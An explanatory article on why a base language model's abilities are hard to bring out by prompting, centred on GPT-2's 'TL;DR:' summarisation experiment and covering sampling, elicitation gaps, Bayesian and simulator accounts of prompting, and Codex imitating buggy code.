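# Why a pure language model's abilities are hard to bring out by prompting: the "tl;dr" summarisation trick and what it shows

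## What a pure language model does with a prompt

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers make one by training a neural network to predict what comes next at each point in a very large body of writing, much of it from the web. A *pure language model*, or *base model*, has had only that training. Chat assistants are trained further on requests paired with good responses, so they normally answer a question. A base model just continues the text it is given, which is called the *prompt*. The text it adds is the *completion*, and its content depends on what kind of document the prompt seems to begin.

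For this reason it can be hard to bring out a base model's abilities. A model may be able to summarise an article and still respond to a plain request for a summary with something else. In 2019, researchers at OpenAI got GPT-2 to summarise articles by adding "TL;DR:", the internet's abbreviation for "too long; didn't read", at the end of each one, and the first users of the larger GPT-3 needed similar tricks for many tasks. This makes such models hard to test, because a wrong answer may mean that the model lacks the ability or only that the prompt was poor.

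### Prediction and sampling

Models of this kind read and write in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 of them. Given the tokens so far, the network puts out a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. The probability of a whole text then follows by multiplication, as Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the 2019 paper that introduced GPT-2, set out:

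p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". With invented numbers, if "Dogs" opens a text with probability 0.001, "chase" follows "Dogs" with probability 0.02, and "cats" follows "Dogs chase" with probability 0.3, then the three words together have a probability of 0.000006. Training adjusts the network with the sole objective of making the texts in its training set more probable. Nothing in that objective favours being helpful or correct, except in so far as correct answers tend to come next in human writing.

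The same network also generates text. It starts from the prompt and gives probabilities for the next token, a separate rule picks one, and the network runs again on the lengthened text. Under *greedy decoding*, the rule always picks the most probable token. Otherwise, it draws a token at random according to the probabilities, usually after adjusting them. *Temperature* adjusts them by raising each probability to the power 1/t, where t is the temperature, and scaling the results to add up to one. With three candidates at 60%, 30% and 10%, a temperature of 0.5 gives about 78%, 20% and 2%. *Top-k sampling* draws only from the k most probable tokens, so k = 2 would exclude the third candidate.

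A completion depends on the rule for picking tokens as well as on the model and the prompt, and the most probable text is often not the best. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), Holtzman, Buys and colleagues gave a version of GPT-2 the opening of a news story about unicorns in the Andes. When they searched for a highly probable continuation, they got the name of a Mexican university over and over. Such loops persist because each repetition of a phrase makes the next one more probable. When they sampled from the unaltered probabilities, they got gibberish about Bolivian cattle. They traced the gibberish to the tail of the distribution, tens of thousands of tokens that are each very unlikely but together come up too often. A bad setting can therefore spoil the output of a model that would otherwise have done the task.

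### A request as the opening of a document

Suppose the prompt is only "What is the longest river in Africa?" On the web, that sentence might open a page that gives the answer. It might also be the first item of a school quiz, in which case the next line is probably another question. Or it might be a forum post, and the next line could easily be someone asking whether this is homework. All three continuations are good predictions, because nothing in the prompt shows that the person who typed it wanted only the answer.

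Real completions from GPT-3, OpenAI's base model of 2020, look much like this. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) prints several. Given a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 continued with three more requests for stories, as if the prompt had come from a list of writing exercises. Asked what a list in a piece of code was for, it gave four lettered options without indicating which was correct. After a nonsense question about why one should eat socks after meditating, it added a different question about socks with a short answer about enlightenment, then another question and answer in the same vein. Ouyang and colleagues did not pick among the outputs, but they chose the prompts to make a point, so the samples can't show how common this behaviour is. GPT-3 did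 answer the question about the code roughly half the time. The prompt was the same each time, so whether GPT-3 explained the code or continued the prompt as an exam question depended on which tokens were randomly drawn.

Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, gave another example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). When asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might go on to explain gravity, relativity and the Big Bang. Leike said this happens because the model guesses at a pattern as though the request were "text on a random webpage".

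OpenAI's remedy was more training. Training after the next-token stage is called *post-training*, and *instruction tuning* is the part that uses requests paired with good responses. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write example responses to prompts and trained GPT-3 on these. The contractors then ranked the resulting model's outputs, and the researchers trained a second network to predict the rankings. Finally, they used reinforcement learning (training by reward) to make the model more likely to produce outputs that the second network scored highly. The final model, InstructGPT, responded to the frog prompt with a story about a frog. The contrast between base and post-trained models is sharpest in GPT-2 and GPT-3, since the pretraining data of more recent base models often includes a fair amount of instruction-like text.

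### Stating the task in the text

It is fair to wonder why a model with no training in any particular task should be able to do tasks at all. Radford and colleagues began from the ordinary way of building such systems. A program that does a single job, say translation from English to French, has to estimate p(output | input), the probability of each possible translation given the sentence. A general system may have to do quite different things with the same sentence, such as translating it or judging its mood, and so it has to estimate

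p(output | input, task)

Earlier researchers had often specified the task through the design of the network, for instance with separate components for separate tasks, but a task can also be stated in words. Radford and colleagues took up a scheme from earlier work in which a translation example is a single sequence: the words "translate to french", then the English text, then the French text. A language model needs no special components to handle this sequence, because the task and the input come before the output, and the model already predicts later tokens from earlier ones.

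"Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners", the GPT-2 paper, argues that a language model could learn to translate without being trained specifically on translation. Given English text followed by its French translation, a conventional translation system learns to predict only the French, while a language model learns to predict the whole sequence. A model that predicted every token as well as possible would therefore predict the French as well as possible too. No real training run reaches that ideal, and in preliminary experiments on tidy sequences like this one, large models did learn the tasks, but much more slowly than under direct supervision. Ordinary web pages are far less tidy. It was still "speculation" that a large enough model would learn tasks from them simply because doing so improves its predictions, and GPT-2 was used to test that idea.

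The training data mattered a great deal for this. To get varied text of tolerable quality, the researchers collected the pages behind 45 million links that users of the discussion site Reddit had posted and that had earned at least three points from other users. After cleaning, this collection, *WebText*, held slightly over 8 million documents and 40 gigabytes of text. Some of the documents contained translations, though nobody had put them there to train a machine. One article quotes a man who hates the word "perfume" and thinks it somewhat better in French, as "parfum". A political report gives a candidate's post in French ("Mentez mentez, il en restera toujours quelque chose"), followed by its meaning in English. In passages like these, the words around the foreign phrase show that the task is translation, and the next few words are the translation itself.

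GPT-2 came in four sizes, and the name usually refers to the largest, which has 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). To get translations from it, Radford and colleagues gave it several pairs in the form "english sentence = french sentence", then a new English sentence and an equals sign. The results were poor. From English into French, it scored 5 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale of 100. This was slightly worse than replacing words one at a time using a bilingual word list. From French into English it scored 11.5, against 33.5 for the best system of the time that had also learned without paired translations. It is surprising that the model could translate at all, because Radford and colleagues had deliberately filtered non-English pages out of WebText, and a later check found only about 10 megabytes of French in it, one part in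 four thousand.

GPT-2 did better at answering questions about a passage. The prompt consisted of the document, the conversation so far and a final "A:", and the model generated the answer by greedy decoding. It scored 55 on a 100-point measure of overlap with the correct answers, where people score 89, and matched or beat three of four baseline systems trained on more than 127,000 question-and-answer pairs. Some of this success came from a simple shortcut, since the model often answered a "who" question with just some name from the document.

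GPT-3 followed in 2020 with much the same design and 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, trained it on 300 billion tokens, mostly from a filtered crawl of the web, with the rest from an enlarged WebText, books and Wikipedia. They tested it without *fine-tuning*, which is further training on the tasks being tested. OpenAI (2020) first gave outside users access through an API, a service that receives and returns text over the internet, which opened as a private beta on 11 June. OpenAI also advertised training on a customer's own examples, but this was not yet available in mid-June, so users could adjust only the prompt and the sampling settings.

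Brown and colleagues also set the standard terms for such prompts. A *zero-shot* prompt contains an instruction or some other cue, but no solved example of the task. A *one-shot* prompt has one solved example, and a *few-shot* prompt has several, typically 10 to 100 in their tests, as many as would fit into the 2,048 tokens GPT-3 could take in at once. The network's parameters stay the same in all three cases. The term "zero-shot" can be misleading in older papers. Radford and colleagues used it for their translation test because they had not retrained the model for it, but their prompt contained many solved examples, which makes it few-shot by the later definition.

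### Ability, test scores and elicitation

In a prompt the task is never a separate setting. The model's prediction has to reflect both what the task probably is and how to do it, and a little bookkeeping makes the consequence plain:

p(output | prompt) = the sum, over all possible tasks, of p(task | prompt) × p(output | prompt, task)

This account does not require the network to carry out the sum internally. In the river example, again with invented numbers, if the bare question leads to a text that gives an answer only 20% of the time, and the answer in those texts is the Nile 95% of the time, then 19% of completions contain the right answer, ignoring the occasional quiz or forum thread that eventually gives it. A tester would conclude that the model is bad at geography. A prompt that raises the 20% to 90% lifts the score to about 86%, even though the model has learned nothing more about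 rivers.

Something similar happened with LAMBADA, a test in which the model has to supply the last word of a passage. GPT-2 first scored 52.66%. Radford and colleagues found that most of its wrong answers could continue the sentence but could not end it. Nothing in the passage marks the missing word as the last one. When they barred a list of common words that usually lead on to more text, the score rose to 63.24%.

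Brown and colleagues dealt with the same problem through the prompt. GPT-3 scored 76.2% on LAMBADA zero-shot. When they rewrote the passages as fill-in-the-blank exercises, with several solved ones at the start, the layout showed that exactly one word was needed, and the score rose to 86.4%. The new format did not always help. With a single solved example GPT-3 scored 72.5%, worse than with none, and the few-shot version lowered the score of the smallest model in the family by almost 20 points, so a prompt that brings out an ability in one model can hide it in another.

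*Performance* is a model's score under a particular prompt and set of sampling settings, while *ability* is, loosely and for now, what the model could do under some suitable set-up. *Elicitation* is the work of getting a model to show an ability it has, whether by prompting, sampling or light further training. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) described GPT-3 as a model that users "coaxed" into tasks with carefully engineered prompts. Elicitation matters to safety testers because a test that misses a dangerous ability can make a model seem safer than it is. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, includes methods ranging from careful prompts to external tools for avoiding such underestimates. *The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 conference paper, notes that people have brought out unsuspected abilities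 in models, sometimes long after their release.

The *elicitation gap* is the difference between what a model scores in a given test and what it could score with the best set-up. Nobody can measure it in full because the best set-up is unknown, but the best one found so far gives a minimum. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) gives a large example from a post-trained model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored about 33% on a set of real software repairs with a simple scaffold (the program around a model that feeds it prompts and runs its commands) and 62.2% with the best public one. Better prompts were only part of the difference, since stronger scaffolds also tend to give a model more computation per problem and to build in knowledge of the test.

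Light further training is the most doubtful way to elicit an ability, because it can also teach the model an ability it lacked. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes a mathematical framework for distinguishing fine-tuning that surfaces an existing ability from fine-tuning that teaches a new one. The distinction is unsettled even for prompting, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Brown and colleagues deliberately chose terms that leave open whether a model given solved examples learns a new task on the spot or recognises one from its training.

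## The "tl;dr" trick: making GPT-2 and GPT-3 summarise

The best-known case of a cue bringing out an ability in a base model is GPT-2's summarising. Radford and colleagues tested it on a standard collection of CNN and *Daily Mail* news stories. Each story comes with a few lines of highlights by the outlet's own journalists, which researchers treat as the reference summary. They added "TL;DR:" after each article, had GPT-2 write 100 more tokens (roughly 70 words), and kept the first three sentences as the summary. For comparison, they also scored what GPT-2 wrote without the cue.

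At each step, the program picked at random between the two most probable tokens (top-k sampling with k = 2). Radford and colleagues preferred this to greedy decoding because it reduced repetition and made the summaries more *abstractive*, meaning that they reworded the article instead of copying its sentences. The testers also had to decide where each summary ended, which they did with the three-sentence rule. A base model may not stop when a summary is complete, since web pages usually go on to something else.

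### How the summaries scored

The scores come from ROUGE, a family of measures that count how much wording a summary shares with the reference. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L takes the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. The version in this experiment balances two things, how much of the summary appears in the reference and how much of the reference appears in the summary:

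F1 = 100 × 2 × matches / (items in the summary + items in the reference)

The items are words for ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L, and pairs of words for ROUGE-2.

An invented example shows the weakness of scoring by word overlap. Suppose the reference is "The replica cave opened in southern France" and a machine writes "The replica cave closed in southern France". Six of the seven words match, so the summary gets 86 on ROUGE-1, 67 on ROUGE-2 and 86 on ROUGE-L, even though it says the opposite. "Visitors can now tour a copy of the cavern" is true, but it gets only 12.5, 0 and 12.5 because the only word it shares with the reference is "the". ROUGE is a poor guide to whether any one summary is accurate. It is more useful as an average over many articles, where it can at least separate texts that cover the same content as the references from texts that are off topic.

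These are the results for GPT-2 and the systems that Radford and colleagues compared it with:

| Source of the summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-Up Sum, the best trained system of the time | 41.22 | 18.68 | 38.34 | 32.75 |
| First three sentences of the article | 40.38 | 17.66 | 36.62 | 31.55 |
| An older type of trained neural network | 31.33 | 11.81 | 28.83 | 23.99 |
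| GPT-2 with "TL;DR:" | 29.34 | 8.27 | 26.58 | 21.40 |
| Three random sentences from the article | 28.78 | 8.63 | 25.52 | 20.98 |
| GPT-2 with no cue | 21.58 | 4.03 | 19.47 | 15.03 |

Without the cue, GPT-2's average score fell by 6.4 points and its ROUGE-2 score fell by half, though the model and the articles were the same. Radford and colleagues took this as evidence that a few words of ordinary language can bring out a particular behaviour in a language model. The 15 points that GPT-2 got with no cue could have come without any summarising, because almost any continuation of an article about a car crash will mention the crash and share many common words with the reference summary.

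Radford and colleagues report results for only one cue and for no cue, so it is unknown whether "Summary:" or "In short," would have done better or worse. Text that restates the article without condensing it could also raise the ROUGE score. Ruling that out requires reading the outputs, and the three they print do look like summaries. They are brief and detached, and they don't continue the story.

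The summaries were still poor. GPT-2 with the cue beat three randomly chosen sentences by only 0.4 points on average, and scored lower than them on ROUGE-2. Copying the first three sentences of the article scored ten points higher than GPT-2. This baseline is hard to beat because reporters put the main facts at the top, and even the best trained system beat it by only 1.2 points.

Radford and colleagues found two common faults when they read GPT-2's summaries. The summaries often focused on the later parts of the article, which are usually less important in a news story. They also mixed up details, such as how many cars were in a crash or whether a logo was on a hat or a shirt. Mixing up a detail barely lowers a summary's ROUGE score, since it may change only one word.

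The bias towards the end may be partly due to GPT-2's context window of 1,024 tokens. Brown and colleagues put the average token at about 0.7 words, so the window could fit an article of roughly 650 words along with its summary. Radford and colleagues don't say what they did with longer articles. If they removed the beginning, GPT-2 never received the sentences most needed for a summary.

One printed example is a report from Yemen that opens with a grandmother, Amina Ali Qassim, who fled her house as missiles fell and spent a night in a village mosque trying to cover a baby's ears. According to GPT-2's summary, Yemen is in a civil war, Saudi Arabia is leading the bombing, and the bombing has gone on for more than two months. This has the form of a summary and is on the right subject, but it leaves out the family. For another article, about billionaires who buy private submarines, GPT-2's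 summary leaves out the billionaires, gives the depth one submarine can reach, and adds that it is suitable for "diving, snorkelling and even snorkel diving".

The reference summaries aren't always a good standard either. The one for the submarine article invites readers to feel like a James Bond villain and ends with the price of a night on board, including a chef and butler. A sober, correct summary would have shared few words with it. This can't explain GPT-2's low rank, because the other systems were scored against the same references, but it makes a score of 21 hard to interpret on its own.

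Some of the test articles may also have been in WebText, GPT-2's training data. Radford and colleagues found about 15% of the news documents from their reading test there, but their overlap analysis doesn't cover the summarisation articles. Any overlap would more likely have raised the score than lowered it, so correcting for it probably wouldn't improve the result.

Radford and colleagues concluded that GPT-2 was recognisably performing the task but that its performance was "rudimentary", and that its zero-shot abilities in general were far from usable in practice. The 6.4-point difference is good evidence that GPT-2 treated "TL;DR:" as a sign that a summary should come next. Its summaries were bad with this cue and these sampling settings, but a better prompt might have improved them. Researchers later trained GPT models specifically to summarise, using human examples or preferences.

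### Why "TL;DR:" works

"TL;DR" began as a reader's complaint about a long post. Writers then started putting it at the end of their own posts, followed by a sentence or two giving the gist. For a model that predicts text, the abbreviation is therefore good evidence that a short restatement comes next, and the text above it is the best guide to what that restatement will contain.

The habit is very common on Reddit. In 2017, Völske and colleagues built a data set from posts whose writers had added such a summary. Researchers later gathered over 9 million such posts from 2005 to 2021, more than twice as many as in the 2017 collection. Most of the summaries are under 40 words. Each post is in effect a solved example of summarisation, with the long text first, then a fixed marker, then the short version.

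Radford and colleagues built WebText from the pages that Reddit users linked to, not from the posts themselves, so GPT-2 probably learned the convention from blogs, forums and other sites where people write much as they do on Reddit. This is an inference, because Radford and colleagues give no examples of a "TL;DR" from WebText and don't report how many it contained.

GPT-3 had more chances to learn the "tl;dr" pattern. According to Brown and colleagues, an enlarged WebText made up 22% of its training mix, and a filtered crawl of the web made up 60%. The crawl could have included discussion pages directly, but the exact source is unknown for GPT-3 too.

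GPT-2 may have struggled with the news articles partly because people mostly write "TL;DR" under their own informal posts, and newspapers seldom print one. The test prompt therefore combined two things that rarely occur together, and the model had to apply a pattern from one kind of writing to another. A "TL;DR" is also often only a sentence or two long, but the testers always kept the first three sentences of GPT-2's output, so the third may often have come after the natural end of the summary.

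A "TL;DR" also doesn't have to be a neutral summary. The one below a long review of two vacuum cleaners could be "buy the cheaper one", and the one below a long story about a bad date could be a joke. Writers use it to say whatever they want an impatient reader to take away, which is the same as an abstract only for some texts.

### Summary prompts for GPT-3

The GPT-3 paper doesn't report a repeat of the experiment with the larger model, or any other summarisation test. Brown and colleagues sort their tests into nine groups, among them translation, reading comprehension and common-sense reasoning. The last group mixes tasks such as arithmetic, unscrambling words, writing news articles and correcting grammar. Most of what is known about summarising with the original GPT-3 comes from less formal sources.

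OpenAI promoted the trick by including a "tl;dr" summary in its gallery of example prompts for the API. The user pastes in a passage and adds the abbreviation at the end. In a thread on OpenAI's user forum titled *Examples are not working properly*, a user reported that the example worked better after switching to "instruct-davinci", a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. Another example in the gallery, for writing advertisements, gave the user poor results with every model they chose. The replies advised changing the prompt first and then the sampling settings. A forum post with no outputs attached is weak evidence, but it suggests that the cue was less reliable than its place in an official gallery implied.

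In his blog post *OpenAI API Alchemy*, Andrew Mayne, who was using the API in his own app, describes a second OpenAI example that took a different approach. The prompt begins with the line "My second grader asked me what this passage means:" (a second grader is seven or eight years old). The passage follows, between two sets of triple quotation marks. Then comes the line "I rephrased it for him, in plain language a second grader can understand:", and another set of triple quotation marks to open the answer.

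This prompt is a short story about a parent and a child that contains no instructions and breaks off where the parent's explanation has to appear. Each part narrows what can come next. The first line introduces the reader, and the quotation marks show where the passage starts and ends, which makes the model less likely to continue it. The second line is in the past tense, so the rephrasing already exists and only has to be quoted. The final quotation marks put the next word inside that quotation and give the completion a natural end, because the quotation has to close at some point.

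Mayne tried it on the first five paragraphs of Wikipedia's article on quantum computing, about 600 words. The completion was a single 64-word sentence explaining that a hundred people working for a hundred years might fail to solve a problem with a regular computer but succeed with a special one called a quantum computer. When he changed "second grader" to "eighth grader" in the opening line, he got six sentences, totalling about 70 words, that mentioned qubits, superposition and quantum logic gates. The two answers were almost the same length, so the child's age mainly affected the vocabulary and how much of the physics was included.

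Mayne was delighted and wrote that the system really gets "what the text is saying", but the answers are less impressive on a closer reading. The one for the younger child leaves out everything about how a quantum computer works. The one for the older child describes classical computers as calculating one bit at a time, which is false of any modern processor, and quantum computing as simply faster, when it is thought to be faster only for certain problems. As with GPT-2, the prompt produced the right kind of text more reliably than correct content. Mayne also shows no run without the story around the passage. He gives no sampling settings and doesn't say how many completions he looked at, so his examples show that GPT-3 could produce such answers but not how often it did.

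The second-grader prompt also sets a different task from "TL;DR:". The task is to make the text simpler for a second grader, rather than shorter for an unspecified reader. A simpler version can be longer than the original if the original is dense enough.

### One passage with four endings

A made-up passage shows how much the last few words of a prompt can decide:

> The council closed the Mill Lane bridge on Monday after an inspection found cracks in two of its supports. Repairs will take six weeks and cost £240,000. Buses will go round by Station Road, which adds ten minutes to the journey into town.

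The completions in the table are illustrations, not real model outputs. In the second-grader prompt, the opening line about the child would go above the passage and the line about rephrasing would go below it.

| Text after the passage | Likely length and tone | Likely reader | Illustrative completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Several more paragraphs of plain news prose | Someone reading the local paper | "A council spokesman said engineers had last examined the bridge in 2016." |
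| "TL;DR:" | One or two clipped, informal sentences | Someone who skipped the article | "Bridge shut for six weeks, buses are slower." |
| The second-grader line | A few short sentences with easy words and a friendly tone | A child of seven or eight | "The bridge has cracks in its legs, so nobody can use it until it's fixed. The bus has to go the long way round." |
| "Comments:" | A string of short remarks, many of them grumpy | Other people who read the article | "Six weeks? They said that about the car park." |

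With no ending, the most likely continuation is more of the article. The model has no source for further facts about Mill Lane, so it has to invent them, and the spokesman and the year 2016 are the sort of details it would invent. The output is a reasonable guess at the next paragraph of a local news story, though a tester who had asked for a summary might record it as both a failure to summarise and a false statement.

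"Comments:" is about as short as "TL;DR:" and goes in the same place, but it prompts for readers' remarks instead of a summary. Those readers have already read the article and have no need to repeat it. Their remarks would still earn a few ROUGE points for words such as "six weeks", which is another reason to treat a low score above zero as weak evidence of summarisation.

The two middle endings both give a version of the passage, and both leave out the £240,000, but for different reasons. The "TL;DR:" version leaves it out for brevity, and a slightly longer one could easily have included it. The version for the child leaves it out because the cost of repairs means little to a seven-year-old. If the reference summary included the cost and the word "supports", the child's version would get a lower ROUGE score for omitting the cost and for using "legs" instead of "supports", even though the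 prompt called for both changes.

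## Why the prompt decides which process the model simulates

The four endings of the Mill Lane passage lead to different completions because each suggests a different source for the text: a newspaper, a forum post, a parent talking to a child, or a column of readers' comments. Several researchers have generalised this observation into an account of prompting. In the simplest version, a base model infers what sort of writer or procedure could have produced the prompt, then continues as that writer or procedure would. The *simulated process* is the kind of writer, document or procedure whose text the model is predicting at a given moment.

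### Inferring where a text came from

The training text of a base model comes from millions of people, and from machines that produce weather reports and server logs. A text is easier to predict if you can guess its source. Suppose that half of all writers use British spelling and half American, and that a writer who has used one keeps to it 99% of the time. In training, the model's penalty for each word is log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability it gave to the word that came next. If it always gives "colour" and "color" a probability of 50% each, the penalty is one bit each time. If it gives 99% to the spelling that matches an earlier "honour" or "honor", the penalty averages about 0.08 bits. The network learns to use the earlier word as evidence about the writer because that lowers the penalty, so nobody has to label the documents as British or American.

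Writers also differ in subject, mood, beliefs and skill, and the same reasoning applies to all of these. Let x be the prompt, y a possible continuation and z a possible source. Then

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, z) × p(z | x)

where Σ stands for the sum over all sources. This has the same form as the earlier sum over tasks, but a source is a broader thing than a task. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024), which describes this as a prominent theory, lets z be anything from a writing style to the hidden coefficients of a regression problem.

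The weight of each source, p(z | x), follows from Bayes' rule:

p(z | x) = p(x | z) × p(z) / Σ p(x | z) × p(z)

The probability of each source given the prompt is how common the source was to begin with, multiplied by how likely it was to produce the prompt, and rescaled so that the probabilities for all sources add up to one.

The "TL;DR:" trick makes a good worked example, here with invented numbers. Suppose a news article has just ended and only three things can come next.

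| What follows the article | Weight before the cue | Chance that it produces "TL;DR:" | Product | Weight after the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More of the article | 0.95 | 0.00001 | 0.0000095 | 0.003 |
| Readers' comments | 0.04 | 0.001 | 0.00004 | 0.013 |
| A summary | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.003 | 0.984 |

The products add up to 0.0030495, and dividing each one by that total gives the last column. The summary goes from the least likely of the three to about 98% likely, even though 70% of summaries don't use the abbreviation. The cue works because it is 30,000 times as likely to appear in a summary as in more of the article, which outweighs the starting odds of 95 to 1 against a summary.

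The weights then affect the prediction. If the next sentence restates the article 90% of the time in a summary, 5% in comments and 1% in more of the article, the cue raises the overall chance of a restatement from about 2% to about 89%.

A cue that is also common outside summaries shifts the weights much less. Suppose "In short," has a chance of 0.05 in a summary, 0.004 in comments and 0.002 in more of the article, where a reporter might use it to sum up a point. The summary's weight is then only 20%, and more of the article is still most likely at 74%. The starting weights matter too. If a summary follows only one news article in 10,000, "TL;DR:" raises its weight to just 38%, behind comments at 50%. Something like this may have limited GPT-2's performance on news stories, though nobody has measured the real weights.

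Sometimes no model, however good, could identify the task from the prompt. Mguni, Ma and Wang (2026), in *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers*, separate working out the task from carrying it out. They prove that if a family of tasks contains more information than the prompts can carry, some tasks become indistinguishable, and some error remains however much the model is trained. In one of their examples, patients report pain on a scale of 1 to 10. Severities of 0.61 and 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1 are both reported as 7, so a model that has only the report must aim for the middle of the range, even if the two patients need different treatment.

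### Concepts, authors and characters

Researchers have proposed several versions of this account, which differ mainly in what they take a source to be. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) gave a mathematical version in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They call the source a *concept* and model each concept as a hidden Markov model, a random process that emits tokens as it moves between unseen states. To generate a document, one draws a concept at random and runs it.

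They illustrate this with a prompt containing the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish". On their account, GPT-3 has learned the pattern of Wikipedia biographies, which tend to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation, and the prompt fits that pattern well enough to bring it out. The fit is far from perfect, because no biography follows "German" with "Mahatma Gandhi".

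Xie and colleagues proved that, in their idealised setting, the prediction converges on the best possible one as the number of examples grows, provided that each example gives more evidence for the right concept than the awkward joins between examples can give against it. If an example is four times as probable under the right concept as under a rival, and a join is at most twice as probable under the rival, then each further example at least doubles the odds in favour of the right concept, and ten examples raise them at least a thousandfold. If a join could favour the rival by a factor of five, the proof would no longer guarantee convergence.

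Xie and colleagues then tested the idea on artificial data. They used five concepts to generate 1,000 documents, about 10 million tokens in total, and trained small networks on them, some with GPT-2's design. The networks' accuracy on prompts of this kind rose with the number and length of the examples, as the theory predicts. When the training data came from only one concept, adding examples didn't help, which makes sense if examples work by identifying a concept. Adding examples also didn't help when the training data was random and contained every possible pair of neighbouring tokens, so variety alone was not enough. Prompts from five concepts absent from the training data failed too, so in this setting a prompt could bring out only a source that the network had already learned.

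Reynolds and McDonell (2021) argued in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* that GPT-3's probabilities cover the ways any person could continue a prompt, not just how one particular person would, so the model resembles "a superposition of authors". When a prompt fits several authors, two samples may contradict each other as if different people had written them.

A good prompt must therefore fit the answer the user wants and be a bad fit for any other continuation. Reynolds and McDonell discuss a prompt that consists of "Translate French to English:" and a French sentence. The model often adds more French, because nothing in the prompt marks the end of the passage to be translated. Putting "French:" before the sentence and "English:" after it makes a second French sentence much less plausible.

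Instructions about manner can go wrong in the same way. A user who asks for thorough, simple explanations and for any mistakes to be pointed out may get a comic dialogue in which the other speaker calls everything wrong and grows increasingly exasperated. Reynolds and McDonell recommend setting up a conversation between a teacher and a student, since readers already expect a teacher to be patient and correct errors. They base this advice on their experience with GPT-3, not on a measured comparison.

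"Simulators", a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, extended the idea from authors to processes of every kind. The essay separates the *simulator*, which is the trained model, from the *simulacra*, which are the characters and situations that appear in its text. The simulator is related to the simulacra as the laws of physics are to the objects that obey them. If a model writes a liar's lines, the wish to deceive belongs to the character, and the same model could write an honest person's lines in the next scene.

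Jacob Andreas's "Language Models as Agent Models", also from 2022, makes the narrower claim that a model predicting a document can form a rough, partial representation of the writer's beliefs and goals. The training data as a whole contradicts itself, since some people write that the Moon landings were faked and many more write that they happened, but a single document usually has one point of view. This would explain why a base model can be consistent within a text but have no consistent opinion across texts. Because the claim is about what happens inside the network, researchers can test it by examining internal activity as well as output.

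"Role play with large language models" (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) applied the idea to chat systems. Its best illustration is a game of twenty questions. A human player thinks of an object at the start. When a chat system plays, the user can ask it to reveal the object, then regenerate the reply, and it may name a different object that fits all the earlier answers equally well. The system did not have to choose an object in advance. Its answers were consistent with a range of possible players, and a random draw picked one at the end. The paper offered role play as a way to describe such behaviour in everyday words without attributing human traits to the system.

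### Skill as part of the simulated process

Sources differ in skill as well as style. If the account is right, a prompt that looks like an unskilled writer wrote it should lead a model to write poorly even if it can do better.

Arram Sabeti, an early user of GPT-3, tried this with fiction in his blog post *GPT-3: Using Fiction to Demonstrate How Prompts Impact Output Quality*. He kept the same invented title and author and varied only the line above them. Under "Here is an award winning short story:", one story described a crowd gathered at a dock "like pilgrims at an altar" while old buses "hissed up the coast". Under "I wrote this short story plz enjoy:", the narrator of one story began by insisting that it was true and that they weren't going to lie about it. Sabeti used four such lines and printed the first five stories for each. He left out 4 of the 24 outputs because they weren't stories;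 one was a copyright notice. He judged the quality himself, knowing which line had produced each story, so this is more an illustration than a test.

Programming allows a fairer test because a computer can check whether code works. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen et al., 2021) introduced Codex, a family of GPT models that OpenAI trained further on public Python code. This further training also used next-token prediction, so Codex counts as a base model.

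Codex reproduced programmers' habits along with their code. When Chen and colleagues asked for a function that checks whether a number is prime, three of the eight samples they print were correct. Another contained only a note to write the function later and a command that does nothing, as is common in real projects. A version trained to write descriptions of code produced "I just found this function online". These last two outputs are reasonable predictions of what a programmer might write, but they are useless to someone who wants a working function or a description of one.

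For the main experiment, Chen and colleagues used 158 programming problems. Each has a short description of what a function should do, a correct solution and a set of automatic checks. For 30 of the problems, they also wrote a solution with a subtle bug. One of these functions should list the planets that orbit between two given planets. It works for Jupiter and Neptune but returns nothing for Earth and Mercury, because it never checks which is closer to the Sun. In another, one wrong variable name makes the program sort the letters of the whole sentence instead of those of each word. Bugs like these are easy to miss because the code often runs without an error.

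Each prompt began with three example problems with correct solutions, three with buggy solutions, or no examples, and ended with the description of a new problem that was not among the examples. The researchers sampled at a low temperature of 0.2. In some prompts, they also added a comment telling the model to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs.

Codex wrote worse code after the buggy solutions than after the correct ones, and the gap grew with the size of the model. The added comment helped a little but didn't close the gap. With no solved problems in the prompt, Codex also did worse than it did after correct ones. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a study of tasks on which larger models do worse, points out that larger versions of Codex wrote more correct code than smaller ones even after buggy prompts, but fell further behind their own results on clean prompts. It classes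 the effect as unwanted imitation, because buggy code on the web is usually followed by more buggy code, and a model trained to predict that text learns to continue the bugs.

Chen and colleagues called this a failure of alignment rather than competence, because Codex could write better code. They counted a model as able to do something if other prompts or light training would bring it out. They also considered whether the buggy prompts made Codex perform worse because they were unlike anything in its training data. They thought this was unlikely to matter much, because the training code came from GitHub, which has plenty of bad code, and they had chosen common kinds of bugs.

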